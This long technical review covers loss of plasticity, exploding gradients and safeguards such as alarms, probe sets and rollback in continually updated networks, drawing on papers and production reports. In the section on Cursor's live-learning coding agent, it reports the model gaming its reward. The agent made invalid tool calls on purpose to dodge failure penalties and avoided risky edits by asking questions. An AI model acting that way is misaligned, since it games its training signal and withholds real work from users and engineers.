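Dead units, ReLU units that output zero for every input, are a strict case of vanishing gradients. Bad updates apparently killed a whole layer of the YouTube model at once, but in long runs units die a few at a time. On the permuted digits, up to 25% of the units had died after 800 tasks of plain gradient descent. With Adam, the share rose early to about 60%, and accuracy fell much further. Adam's overshoot after a task change probably contributed.

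Lillo and Cheney (2025), in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, varied how much gradient a unit passes when its input is negative. ReLU passes none, while "leaky" versions pass a little because they have a small slope for negative inputs. With slopes near zero, about 45% of units were inactive. Networks with more inactive units tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.51, so inactivity accounts for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy.

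The best slopes were between 0.6 and 0.9. With slopes closer to 1, few units died, but the curvature of the loss spiked and accuracy fell again. When classes arrived in sequence, a leaky ReLU with a randomly varying slope scored 33.0% and ReLU scored 24.4%, although their scores were within two points of each other in ordinary training. The sequential scores probably reflect forgetting as well as loss of plasticity.

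Another experiment multiplied the inputs to every activation function by a fixed factor for one pass through the data, then restored the normal scale. Networks with sigmoid or tanh units, which are flat at both ends, stayed stuck afterward in about half of the runs, compared with about 13% for networks with leaky versions of ReLU.

Dead units can't be the whole explanation, however. In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023), Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues found that networks with leaky units, which always pass some gradient, also lost plasticity.

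### Weights that outgrow their updates

Doubling all the weights before a normalisation layer leaves the network's output unchanged, so only the direction of the weight vector matters. If the vector becomes c times longer, the gradient becomes c times smaller, because the same absolute change now turns the vector less. The update is therefore also c times smaller, which makes it c² times smaller relative to the vector's length.

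Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, express this as an effective step size, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector:

- for plain gradient descent, η / ‖w‖²
- for Adam and similar optimisers, which cancel the gradient's scale, η / ‖w‖

If the weights grow tenfold, learning slows by a factor of 100 under gradient descent and 10 under Adam.

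The weights tend to grow because scaling the weight vector doesn't change the output. The gradient is therefore at right angles to the vector, and a step in that direction makes the vector longer. Suppose the vector starts with a length of 10 and each update moves it by 0.1 at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, its length after a million updates is √(100 + 1,000,000 × 0.01), or about 100, and Adam's effective step size is a tenth of what it was. This is an approximation because Adam's updates are only roughly at right angles to the vector.

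The gradient shrinks here, but in proportion to the growth of the weights, and Adam slows down even though it compensates for small gradients. "Vanishing step" is therefore a more accurate name than "vanishing gradient". An engineer can detect the problem by dividing the length of each update by the length of the weights. Without normalisation, growing weights can instead make the gradient larger, because they raise the factors in the layer product.

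On the permuted digits, the weights grew steadily as accuracy fell, and the methods that kept the weights small all reduced the loss of plasticity. Normalisation improved accuracy at first, but accuracy later fell below that of the plain network. A shrinking effective step size could explain that reversal, though Dohare and colleagues didn't test this.

### Curvature and singular values

Rising sharpness can slow learning without causing divergence, because the direction in which the loss curves most sharply limits the step size. If the curvature is 1,000 in one direction and 1 in another, each update shrinks the error in the flatter direction by at most 0.2%. Learning also stalls if the curvature in many directions falls almost to zero.

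Lewandowski and colleagues studied this second case by training small networks with four different activation functions on 1,280 digits whose labels they kept reshuffling. None of the usual signs, such as inactive units or shrinking updates, matched the loss of plasticity in every network. For example, updates got longer in the network with the leaky activation function as it lost plasticity. A better match was the number of directions in which the loss curved noticeably at the start of a new task. This number fell when networks lost plasticity and stayed fairly constant when they didn't. The same pattern held on four larger benchmarks.

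Lewandowski and colleagues estimated the curvature from the gradients of individual examples, so a direction is missing from the estimate when no example's gradient has any component in it. The gradient has vanished in that direction, even if its total length looks normal. This evidence is correlational, and they say it isn't clear why training removes these directions. Wider or deeper networks only delayed the loss.

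*SingularClip* (Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand, 2026) proposes that a network can stop learning because its weight matrices shrink the backward signal much more in some directions than in others. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks signals in different directions. If they are 1 and 0.01, a backward signal with components (1, 1) along the two directions comes out as (1, 0.01). Its length falls by only 29%, but a new task that depends on the second direction gets almost no gradient.

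In an image network learning random labels, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value grew roughly exponentially in every layer except the last. Kastner and colleagues also tested directly whether small singular values slow learning. They built networks with only a few singular values at normal size and the rest 100,000 times smaller. The fewer normal values a network had, the longer it took to learn a set of digits. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they set the singular values themselves, although each network learned only one fixed task. They also prove that in a two-layer linear network, the minimum time to learn a new task can grow with the logarithm of the ratio, so exponential growth in the ratio can make that time rise steadily from task to task.

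### Which measurements predict the loss

Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, tested whether such measurements can tell which of two saved copies of a network will learn a new task better. Their own measure, "optimisation readiness", uses the gradient g on the new task, the loss L and the variance V of the gradient between batches:

readiness = (‖g‖² / L) × ‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + V)

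The first factor is high if the gradient is large relative to the remaining loss, and the second is high if batches agree on the gradient's direction. The table shows how often each measure correctly predicted which copy's loss would fall by a larger percentage in the next update. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Measure | Slowly changing regression | Permuted digits |
|---|---|---|
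| Optimisation readiness | 98.7% | 90.6% |
| Diversity of the last layer's features | 69.8% | 85.8% |
| Number of curvature directions | 73.4% | 82.1% |
| Share of active units | 67.1% | 34.6% |

On the digits, the copy with more active units usually learned worse. Readiness has a built-in advantage when improvement is measured after one small update, because the loss then drops by roughly the step size times ‖g‖². But it scored 97.7% and 89.9% even when Wang and colleagues measured the improvement over 100 updates. Computing readiness requires labelled examples of the new task, which a recommender has but a classifier adapting to unlabelled images lacks. All the networks were tiny, with at most 100 units per layer.

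### Replacing units, limiting weights and raising the step size

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces the least useful units during training:

1. For each unit, it keeps a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. It exempts new units for a set number of updates so that they have time to become useful.
3. From time to time, it picks the unit with the lowest average. At a typical rate, it replaces one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 updates.
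4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero.

Because its outgoing weights start at zero, the new unit doesn't disturb the output when it is added, which is useful in a live model. Those weights still get a gradient as long as the unit is active, and the incoming weights start to learn once the outgoing ones are no longer zero.

On Continual ImageNet, this method kept learning well for 5,000 tasks. On the last task, it reached its best accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, while a fresh network needed about 125. It also removed the loss of learning ability in the network that learned 100 classes. But it evaluates units using only current data, so in a shopping recommender, it could replace a unit that would be useful again in December. Dohare and colleagues say it doesn't address forgetting.

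Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, also kept the network learning for 5,000 tasks on Continual ImageNet, but only slowed the loss of learning ability on the permuted digits. For the simulated ant, the pull had to be so strong that the agent got stuck with a mediocre way of walking. Shrink and Perturb, which combines weight decay with small random changes to the weights, almost eliminated the loss of learning ability on the digits, but only when the random changes were the right size.

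Normalize-and-Project, a method from Lyle's group, rescales each layer's weights to their original length after every update, so the effective step size changes only when engineers adjust the step size. In the 2025 paper, Lyle and colleagues use this control to raise the step size again during training. They trained image networks first on 10%, 50% or 100% of a dataset, then on all of it. Networks trained with projection and a second period of large steps reached the same final accuracy whichever share they had seen first. Without projection, networks that started on less data did worse.

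They also automated the decision by raising the step size whenever a statistical test detected a change in the loss. This could be dangerous in a deployed model, because a jump in the loss may mean that the data have shifted and the model has to learn faster, but it may also be the start of a divergence, which larger steps would make worse. In their experiments with Atari agents, repeated increases helped on some games and caused instability on others. Performance was best when they stopped raising the step size after an early phase and kept it low afterward.

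### Keeping singular values near one

Projection controls only the total size of a layer's weights. A layer with singular values of 1.4 and 0.2 has the same total size as one whose singular values are both 1, since the squares add up to 2 in both cases, but it passes back only a fifth of the signal in one direction.

Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, therefore pull every singular value towards 1. For each weight matrix they add the penalty

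(σ_1² − 1)² + (σ_2² − 1)² + …

where the σs are its singular values. Their optimiser, AdamO, applies the penalty separately from Adam's running averages, and this adds a few percent to the training time. It can also revive dead units. A dead unit gets no gradient from the data, but the penalty acts directly on its weights and pushes them away from the directions of the other units' weights. As the active units change, this push can move a dead unit back to where it responds to some inputs, though nothing guarantees it.

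AdamO matched or beat the older methods in runs of up to 1,000 image tasks. It also kept its performance on four miniature Atari games that alternated for 1.2 billion steps, while ordinary PPO lost its ability to learn. Its lead was small on a task with reshuffled labels, where most methods were close to the maximum score.

SingularClip changes the weights less often but more abruptly. At fixed intervals, it raises every singular value below 1/c to 1/c and lowers every value above c to c. With c = 2, a value of 3 becomes 2 and a value of 0.01 becomes 0.5. SingularClip had the best training accuracy of the seven methods compared on five benchmarks, most with 100 tasks and one with 500.

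Two details make these results less convincing for a deployed model. In the image experiments, the clipping interval equalled the length of a task, so the method benefited from advance information about when the data would change. Clipping also changes the model's output immediately, since raising a value from 0.01 to 0.5 makes signals in that direction 50 times stronger. Engineers could serve users from a separate copy while they retrain the clipped model.

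The method can also hurt performance when loss of plasticity isn't the problem. Kastner and colleagues trained simulated robots with SAC and applied either SingularClip or full resets every 200,000 steps. With one update per step, plain SAC beat both. With four or eight updates per step, loss of plasticity was a bigger problem, and both interventions performed much better than plain SAC, with SingularClip beating resets.

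### Abrupt and gradual change

Shuffling every pixel or label at once is an extreme kind of drift. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) tested whether this abruptness causes much of the loss of plasticity. In one experiment, a network memorised random labels for images of digits, and each new task gave the same images new random labels. When the labels changed abruptly, accuracy fell from 100% to chance level after about 50 tasks. Liu and Mou then changed the labels in steps, blending each old label into an even mix of all classes and then blending that mix into the new label. With two steps the decline was milder, and with fifty, accuracy stayed almost perfect.

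The halfway point might explain part of this benefit. An even mix trains the network not to be confident about anything, which may work like a partial reset. But gradual change also preserved plasticity in a small language model with no such halfway point, where new examples replaced a growing share of the old ones.

Liu and Mou also prove that gradient descent can follow a slowly moving minimum if each change is small enough and the network has time to converge in between. They model each change as a slight linear transformation of the weights, so the network could always fit the new data as well as it could fit the old, which isn't guaranteed in a real data stream.

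Other experiments show that a network can lose its ability to learn even when its data changes gradually. In Dohare and colleagues' slowly changing regression task, one input bit flipped at a time, yet the error of ReLU networks rose to that of a linear model within 3 million examples. Those networks had only five hidden units, so they had to keep relearning with very little capacity.

Language models provide a more realistic test. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each. After every full rotation, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, a language outside the rotation, to measure how fast it learned, then discarded the copy. All the models eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly. The smallest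 began to slow after the first rotation, and the 83-million-parameter model only after the seventh, or 280 billion tokens.

Larger models kept their ability to learn for longer, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset the optimiser at each change of language, so outdated averages in Adam don't explain the result. They also saw a decline when the mixture of languages stayed constant. Growing weights and inactive units accompanied the decline in learning, but the researchers found no single cause.

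Most recommenders are closer to the gradual case. Tastes and catalogues shift a little each day, and YouTube's moving window smooths the change further, so benchmarks with shuffled pixels probably exaggerate how quickly such a model would lose plasticity. But deployed networks do face abrupt changes, for example when a robot's leg stops responding or engineers add a new input to a recommender. Liu and Mou's runs also covered at most about 100 tasks, while a recommender may train continuously for years. Their results suggest that these systems are less likely to lose plasticity suddenly, but don't rule out a slow loss.

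### Repeated edits to a language model

Engineers can also change individual facts in a language model, such as the name of a country's president, without retraining it. Common methods calculate a small change to the weight matrices of one or a few layers that makes the model give the new answer. A single edit usually does little harm, but after many edits the weights can grow until the model's general abilities degrade.

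How fast a matrix grows depends on how closely its edits align in direction. Suppose each edit adds a change whose norm is 1% of the original matrix's. If 10,000 edits point in unrelated directions, their sum has about the same norm as the original, and the matrix's norm grows by about 41%. If they all point in the same direction, the norm becomes about 100 times as large. Even a small shared component eventually dominates, because it grows in proportion to the number of edits, while the unrelated components grow only with the square root of that number.

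In a network with skip connections, a layer with much larger weights can make the other layers' contributions negligible, and this causes the damage here, rather than a vanishing gradient. Capping the norm of each edited matrix would be the counterpart of projection, but it would also limit how strongly later edits can take effect.

*On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a related failure in models that must remove one piece of knowledge after another. According to the paper, the mechanisms behind ordinary loss of plasticity don't transfer directly to unlearning, because the objectives and the constraints on the weights differ. Editing may differ as well. An edited model could give worse answers and still learn normally from new data, which could be checked with a test like the one with Vietnamese.

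## Reports from systems that update in production

Most of the experiments so far ran on benchmarks, simulations or replayed logs, but some companies have also described what goes wrong in models that keep updating while people use them. Apart from YouTube's work on clipping, the fullest account of gradients in such models is the one Li and colleagues published in October 2026 about a short-video recommender at Google.

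### A remedy for each stage of the cascade

In the cascade that Li and colleagues propose, the gradient explodes first, then the weights, then the loss. They tried a remedy at each stage and compared it with a baseline that used Adam, a basic step-size schedule and no special safeguards:

- Gradient: a smoother version of the ReLU activation function, normalisation inside the attention layers, and clipping of the overall gradient norm.
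- Weights: a cap on the values that pass through the dense layers. Despite the label, this limits the signals and leaves the weights themselves free.
- Loss: Huber loss, which grows more slowly for large errors, in place of squared error on some tasks that predict an amount.

Another run combined all of these. The table shows changes relative to the baseline. The gradient norm is measured before clipping and excludes the embeddings.

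| Remedy | Gradient norm | Training loss | AUC, task 1 | AUC, task 2 | Regression error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −63.7% | −3.6% | +0.05% | +0.19% | −0.13% |
| Weights | −19.6% | −7.2% | +0.03% | +0.06% | −0.09% |
| Loss | −66.7% | −62.5% | +0.21% | +0.38% | +0.16% |
| All | −83.6% | −64.8% | +0.25% | +0.38% | −0.03% |

The small accuracy gains may matter. If the baseline AUC was about 80, a gain of 0.25% is 0.2 points, twice what YouTube counts as very significant. But the smallest gains could easily be noise. A gain of 0.03% would be only 0.024 points, while the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same model at YouTube was as high as 0.13 points. Li and colleagues report neither the baseline AUC nor the variation between runs.

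The gradient remedy bundles three changes, so it isn't clear which of them caused the improvement. The remedies also overlap somewhat, since the combined run cut the gradient norm by less than the 90% or so expected if they had acted independently.

### What the Huber result can prove

The largest effects in the table come from the loss remedy, and part of them is arithmetic. Common software libraries compute squared error as e², where e is the prediction error, and Huber loss as

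½e² if |e| is at most d, and d × (|e| − ½d) if it is larger.

With d = 1, a prediction that is off by 10 has a squared error of 100 with a slope of 20, but a Huber loss of 9.5 with a slope of 1. Switching to the Huber loss therefore cuts the loss by about 90% and the gradient from this example by 95%, although the prediction is just as wrong. Even for an error of 0.5, both the loss and the slope halve. Li and colleagues don't give their exact formulas, but with these standard ones the switch would at least halve the regression part of the loss and of the output slope without any change in the model's behaviour.

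Backpropagation starts from the slope of the loss, so a flatter loss gives a smaller gradient in any network, including one that never diverges. The fall in the gradient is therefore not strong evidence that the loss feeds back into the gradient, though it has been read that way.

The AUC gains are better evidence, because they occurred on two classification tasks whose loss function hadn't changed. One explanation is that large regression errors had been disturbing layers that the tasks share, as Tang and colleagues suspected at YouTube. Another is that Huber loss reduced the regression task's influence on the shared layers, which let classification improve while regression got worse. The regression error rose by 0.16%, though that measure squares the errors and so favours a model trained on squared error. Multiplying the original regression loss by a constant below 1 would have been a useful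 control. If that had improved the classification tasks as much, outliers would have had little to do with the gains.

### Which explosion comes first

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm the order of events from their averages. Their account of how exploding gradients lead to exploding weights also has a gap, because it relies on the rule for plain gradient descent, while their baseline used Adam. At the usual settings, Adam's updates overshoot about sevenfold at most after a sudden jump in the gradient. Weights can still explode under Adam, but probably through many updates in the same direction, and the loss may already be rising by then.

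In the linear unit whose inputs doubled, the gradient, weight and error all rise together because each overshoot makes the next one larger, so it can be hard to tell which one started the divergence. Logging the gradient norm, weight norm and loss at every step of a few real divergences would show whether the recommender behaved differently. The paper's only weight measurement is an 11.6% fall in the weight norm under the weight remedy.

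### The stress tests

The most convincing result is that the model with all the remedies finished training under conditions where the baseline consistently diverged. Li and colleagues created these conditions by raising the step size fivefold or using network designs known to be unstable.

This is good evidence that the package widens the range of safe settings, but weaker evidence about any single remedy, because they report these tests only for the combination. They don't give the number of runs or compare the package with Clippy, although they cite Clippy as an option. Raising the step size fivefold is also a different kind of stress from a sudden change in what users watch.

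Li and colleagues also report that indicators of clipping activity fell more than 28,000-fold, but the comparison is with runs that had already diverged, in which clipping would be extreme. They report neutral results from 12 A/A arms as well, but don't explain what these arms compared. An A/A test normally gives two groups identical treatment to check that the test itself is sound.

### Other recommenders and a factory

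Meta (2024) describes the safeguards around its advertising models, which it refreshes continuously. Its Snapshot Validator tests each new copy of a model on held-out data to determine whether it may serve users. Meta credits the validator with cutting "model snapshot corruption" by 74% in two years. Meta also reports performance gains from gradient clipping and lists loss divergence among the problems that its training techniques reduce, but the frequency of divergence is unknown. Meta doesn't give the number of corrupted copies or say what corrupted them, and the cause could presumably be a bad data feed rather than an exploding gradient.

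An ad-click model can start to overestimate click rates without any change in its AUC. Advertisers often pay per click, so the predicted click rate is used to calculate the value of showing an ad. If a model starts to predict 10% for every ad with a true rate of 5%, and 4% for every ad with a true rate of 2%, the ranking and AUC don't change, but every ad is overvalued. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) lists calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, among the main engineering concerns for Google's ad-click models. Meta notes that its calibration step trains in real time and is more sensitive than its other models to shifts in traffic.

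*TAGR* (2026) describes an advertising system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that updates from live-stream logs and serves more than 400 million people a day. One network proposes ads and another, the reward model, estimates how valuable each proposal is. The two share embeddings and learn from the same stream. To keep the estimates stable, the system blocks gradients from passing back through the reward model while it scores proposals. Otherwise the proposing network could perhaps raise its scores by shifting the shared embeddings instead of finding better ads. This would resemble the problem of learning agents, whose updates move their own targets.

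Factories have less tolerance for unstable updates. A soft sensor is a model that uses readings from other instruments to estimate something hard to measure directly, such as a chemical concentration. Wang, Yang and Lou (2024) write in *Approximated Orthogonal Projection Unit* that no single update may cause large swings, because controllers downstream could act on them. The plant also has to use the latest weights, whatever their quality. They trained eight networks on public data from a sulphur recovery unit, and four fluctuated heavily from update to update.

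The Autoformer network avoided the large swings but explained only 16% of the variation on a second chemical dataset, while a network that did fluctuate explained 69%. These figures come from each network's best moment in training, but an operator who must always use the latest weights can't choose that moment. The experiment was also a replay, with no live controller.

### Faster updates leave less time for checks

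How much harm a divergence does depends partly on how quickly new weights reach users. Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025) traces how the company shortened this delay for its recommenders:

| Period | Delay from training to use | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | 3 to 6 hours, later 1 to 2 for some models | Whole copies of the model, loaded every few hours |
| 2022–2023 | 10 to 30 minutes | Partial updates about every 15 minutes |
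| From 2024 | About a minute | Each block of weights sent as soon as it changes |

Meta has three levels of checking for new model versions. The most careful tests a new version for tens of minutes, then loads it on 10% of the serving machines and monitors them for another 15 minutes. A lighter option takes a few minutes. The fastest runs only basic checks and relies on detecting failures quickly and restoring older weights. Meta uses the most careful level for full copies of a model, which can differ a lot from the previous version, and lets teams choose between the other two for partial updates. Meta says the fastest level assumes that failures are rare and that the benefit of fresher recommendations outweighs the harm they cause.

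How often a service publishes its model affects the pattern of harm from a training failure more than the expected amount. Suppose a model breaks for ten minutes during training and then recovers, which Tang and colleagues would call a micro-divergence. If the service publishes a copy every three hours, there is about a 6% chance that it publishes a broken one, which users then get for three hours. If it publishes every minute, users always get broken copies, for about ten minutes. The expected time on bad weights is ten minutes in both cases. But publishing every minute leaves too little time for the careful checks that would probably have caught the bad three-hour copy, so a service that does this has to take micro-divergence more seriously than one that publishes rarely.

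During a partial update, a machine may serve a mixture of old and new weights, sometimes for half an hour, so a test of the complete new version doesn't cover exactly what users get. Meta found that this mixture doesn't harm prediction quality in many recommenders. That makes sense when weights change slowly, but it may not hold during a divergence, when one layer's weights could change a lot before the next layer's arrive.

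*Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes another Kuaishou model, with 160 million parameters, whose learner sends new weights to the serving machines in real time. Kuaishou's live-stream system synchronises weights only periodically, so a burst of bad updates could take longer to reach its users.

### What share of outages is numerical?

Reviews of outages start from failures, so they should be less selective than reports about a successful remedy. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) drew on almost 15 years of experience at Google to examine outages of one of its largest and oldest continuous training pipelines. They classified each outage by whether it was a machine-learning problem and whether it was a distributed-computing problem, and found that most had little to do with machine learning.

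McGlohon (2021), in *Demystifying ML in Production*, reports that 30% of the outages in this review were inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems. These figures come from separate classifications, so the same outage could count in both. She lists badly checked software releases, overloaded machines and unexpected interactions between systems among the usual causes.

Numerical failures caused at most 30% of that pipeline's outages, assuming they were all classed as machine-learning problems. The true share is probably much lower, since that category presumably also includes problems such as unsuitable training data. The outage history goes back to around 2005, before deep networks were common in production, so many of the outages probably involved simpler models without many layers. Outage counts could also miss networks that slowly lose their ability to learn, since these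 may never cause an outage.

Other lists of failures are just as hard to convert into a figure for gradients:

- O'Reilly, the technical publisher, has a reliability handbook that names missing or badly formatted data, software bugs, misconfiguration, shortages of computing resources, and hardware and distributed-system faults as the most common failures of training pipelines.
- *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) found that poor output quality was the problem practitioners met most often, at 38%. They blamed drift, bad data and unusual inputs.
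- *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts incidents in services that run AI models into four groups. It places "invalid weights" among configuration failures, next to missing headers.

*SRE for ML* (Underwood, 2021) proposes tracking events such as stuck training, a significant change in model quality, or a model that won't load. Divergence or a numerical crash could cause any of these, as could a full disk or a faulty data feed. The categories are sensible for an engineer who has to restore a service, but they record symptoms rather than causes.

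Even a careful investigation may not find a single correct cause. According to Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, many severe incidents at the company begin with upstream data changes, such as unexpected missing values, shifts in distribution or changes in format. Uber retrains many of its models daily or weekly, so these aren't online updates in the narrow sense. But if a team upstream of an online model started reporting distances in metres instead of kilometres, the model could crash as the linear unit did. An outage review would probably classify this, correctly, as a data fault, although an exploding gradient would have caused the crash. Either a unit check on the data or a normalised step would have prevented it.

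In the one large pipeline with a published breakdown of its outages, ordinary software and data faults cause most of them. The share that involves exploding or vanishing gradients is unknown, and it may differ a lot between pipelines, since the YouTube model diverged in every run without gradient clipping.

### Language models that learn from their users

The coding company Cursor has published the most concrete account of a language model that learns from live use. Jackson and colleagues first used the method on Tab, Cursor's code-completion model, and then on Composer, its coding agent. In each five-hour cycle, Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. In live comparisons with Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster.

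Jackson and colleagues don't mention exploding gradients, divergence or numerical crashes. Their reward signal is so noisy that they need large batches, which dilute any one extreme example, so these problems would be less likely than in a system that learns from single examples. A version with obviously broken weights would also fail the tests before release. Training runs may still have diverged, and Cursor may have seen no reason to write about it.

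The failures they do describe come from the reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model called a tool, such as a file reader, in an invalid way. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid a penalty. Engineers fixed this by counting such calls as failures. Later the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The rate of edits would have dropped steeply if the engineers hadn't noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

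Each of these updates reinforced behaviour that earned reward, so the gradients may have looked normal. The same was true of the image classifiers whose updates pushed them towards one confident answer, where clipping could only delay the collapse. Cursor has an advantage over those classifiers because its users react to bad behaviour and its engineers can correct the reward.

Frequent releases also let small declines add up. At one version every five hours, a month contains 144 versions. If each were 0.1% worse than the last on some measure, no single comparison would look alarming, but the final version would be about 13% worse than the first. A team that compares each version only with its predecessor would miss this. Comparing each version with a fixed one from the start of the month would show the decline. Meta warns of the same effect in its advertising models, where small losses of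 quality are hard to tell apart from normal changes in traffic.

### Why published failures are a poor sample

Companies mostly write about failures after they have fixed them. Li and colleagues, Meta and Uber all describe problems in order to present a solution, so readers learn about the faults that the solution handles. A firm that has no remedy for its diverged recommender has little reason to publish. Some failures become known anyway. Underwood (2021) says in *ML Outage Fable* that model quality is so hard to monitor that many incidents are "detected first in public". But outsiders who notice bad recommendations can't tell whether the model diverged or a data feed broke.

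These reports are most useful as evidence that a problem occurs. YouTube and Google show that large recommenders do diverge on production data, and Cursor's account shows that a live language model can learn to exploit its reward. Meta's practice of holding back new versions for half an hour or more also suggests that bad ones sometimes appear. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of updates over a stated period, a fixed definition of divergence, and a count that includes the episodes engineers caught before release. Google's paper comes closest to having this data, because Google tracked the gradient norm and the loss over time, but it reports no count of divergences in the live system.

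## Tests of monitoring, rejected updates and rollback

Clipping, bounded steps and resets all change how a model learns. Other safeguards leave the optimiser alone and check its work from outside:

- A non-finite check stops an update if the loss, the gradient or a weight is infinite or "not a number".
- An alarm goes off when the gradient norm, the weight norm or the loss leaves its usual range.
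- A probe set is a small, fixed set of labelled examples on which the system tries out new weights before accepting them.
- A separate serving copy answers users with slightly older weights while another copy learns.
- Rollback restores an earlier saved copy of the weights.
- Freezing stops the updates altogether.

Almost all the evidence on these safeguards comes from fixed datasets, simulators or replayed records. The exception below is Cursor, which tests each new version of a model that learns from live users but hasn't published how many versions failed.

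### Alarms

A check for non-finite values takes little compute but detects problems late. In the linear unit whose inputs doubled, it would have stopped the updates only long after the weight had become useless. The check is also easy to get wrong in code, because >, <, >= and <= all return false when either value is NaN ("not a number"). The rule "reject if the loss is above 5" therefore accepts a NaN loss, while "accept only if the loss is at most 5" rejects it.

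Some alarms can go off before the loss rises. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, trained small transformers to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 97. The loss in such runs sometimes jumps at least tenfold, although the data never change. They set the alarm thresholds on one group of runs and then counted, on new runs, how many of 23 spikes each alarm had announced in the 500 updates beforehand:

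| Signal | Spikes announced | False alarms per 10,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Roughness of the loss (step-to-step changes relative to overall variation) | 23 | 2.44 |
| Similarity of successive fluctuations in the weight norm | 23 | 2.34 |
| Smallest recent gradient norm | 22 | 2.34 |
| Largest recent update norm | 15 | 2.34 |
| Smallest recent weight norm | 14 | 3.40 |

The weight norm itself was a poor signal, but the pattern of its fluctuations was among the best signals. The smallest gradient norm also worked well, which would fit the finding that Adam is most sensitive after a stretch of tiny gradients.

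At this false-alarm rate, a model that updates once a second would get about 21 false alarms a day. If each one triggered a rollback of 500 updates, the model would lose about 12% of its updates. Alarms like these are better suited to less disruptive responses, such as a smaller step size or a pause in sending new weights to users. They probably can't predict a spike caused by a sudden change in the data, since the earlier loss would show no sign of it.

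*Feature Lottery?* (2026) found a similar limit with a signal taken from a network's internal representations. When disturbances to training acted gradually, the signal changed about eight epochs (passes through the data) before accuracy did. In a sudden failure, it changed within a single batch. In one gradual case the change that followed was an improvement, so the signal didn't show whether the coming change would be good or bad. These figures come from one run per condition, with thresholds chosen afterwards.

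*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models with reinforcement learning before release, gives the usual warning time as 30 to 100 steps. The warning signs it lists include a spike in the gradient norm and a steady fall in the entropy of the model's output. This experience is useful, but it doesn't replace a count of missed failures and false alarms.

### Agreement between gradients

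Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, measured how closely the gradients from different batches agree in direction. They trained language models of 124 to 774 million parameters and disturbed them partway through training, for example by raising the step size tenfold for ten steps, adding noise to the weights or flipping the signs of some gradients. Agreement collapsed immediately after the disturbance, and the pattern was similar across disturbances and model sizes.

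Agreement dropped after the disturbance, so it offers quick detection but not advance warning. It could still help a system that serves predictions from a separate copy of the model, if agreement falls before the predictions get much worse. A learner that updates on single examples has no batches to compare and would have to collect gradients over time.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model on undisturbed runs to summarise several signals at once, including agreement and recent performance. In runs that collapsed, this summary moved away from normal before performance fell. But they found this order by looking back at runs whose outcome they already knew, and they say they aren't offering a predictive tool. Using the summary as an alarm would require a threshold fixed in advance and a measured false-alarm rate on healthy runs.

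### Trying out each update

Or (2026), in *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training*, tested a controller that can reject an update. It works as follows:

1. The optimiser proposes new weights.
2. The controller computes their loss on 16 fixed probe examples.
3. It subtracts a moving average of the probe losses of earlier accepted updates.
4. If the difference is at most a tolerance ε, it accepts the update, saves the weights and the optimiser's state, and adds the new probe loss to the average.
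5. Otherwise it restores the last saved weights and optimiser state.

One test used an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10. The other used a small transformer that predicted the next character in a text made by repeating one phrase. Each run lasted 250 updates, and both tests used 20 random seeds. The experiment multiplied the gradients by 300 for ten updates, starting at update 120.

Without the controller, the probe loss jumped and recovered slowly, with large differences between runs. The controller lowered the peak and sped up recovery in both settings, and it rarely rejected updates outside the disturbance. A simpler rule, which rolled back when the training loss jumped, reacted later and raised many false alarms, because that loss varies from batch to batch.

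The extra work took less than 4.5% of the image network's training time, and the saved copy sat in ordinary memory rather than on the graphics chip. This overhead grows as batches get smaller. Or's estimate of it is the number of probe examples divided by three times the batch size, which gives about 4% for batches of 128 and 8% for batches of 64. For a learner that updates on single examples, the probe would take about five times as much computation as the learning.

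The disturbance is also less severe than it sounds, because both networks trained with AdamW, which mostly cancels the gradient's scale. At the usual settings, Adam's formulas put the ten disturbed updates at only a few times their normal size. Afterwards, the running average of squared gradients, v, still contains the enormous values from the disturbance, so updates shrink to around a seventieth of normal for the rest of the run. These very small updates may largely explain the slow recovery without the controller. Rollback fixes the problem because it restores Adam's averages as well as the weights. Restoring only the weights would leave the updates too small. Clipping the gradient norm would also have undone much of the disturbance, so the most needed comparison is with clipping.

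### Gates that reject too much

Rejecting updates has a cost, since some of the rejected ones would have helped. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives a simple condition for when a gate does more good than harm. It concerns skills that an AI agent stores, but the arithmetic applies to weights too. Accepted updates help on average if

π × α × G > (1 − π) × β × L,

where π is the share of proposed updates that are good, α and β are the shares of good and bad ones that the gate accepts, G is the average gain and L the average loss.

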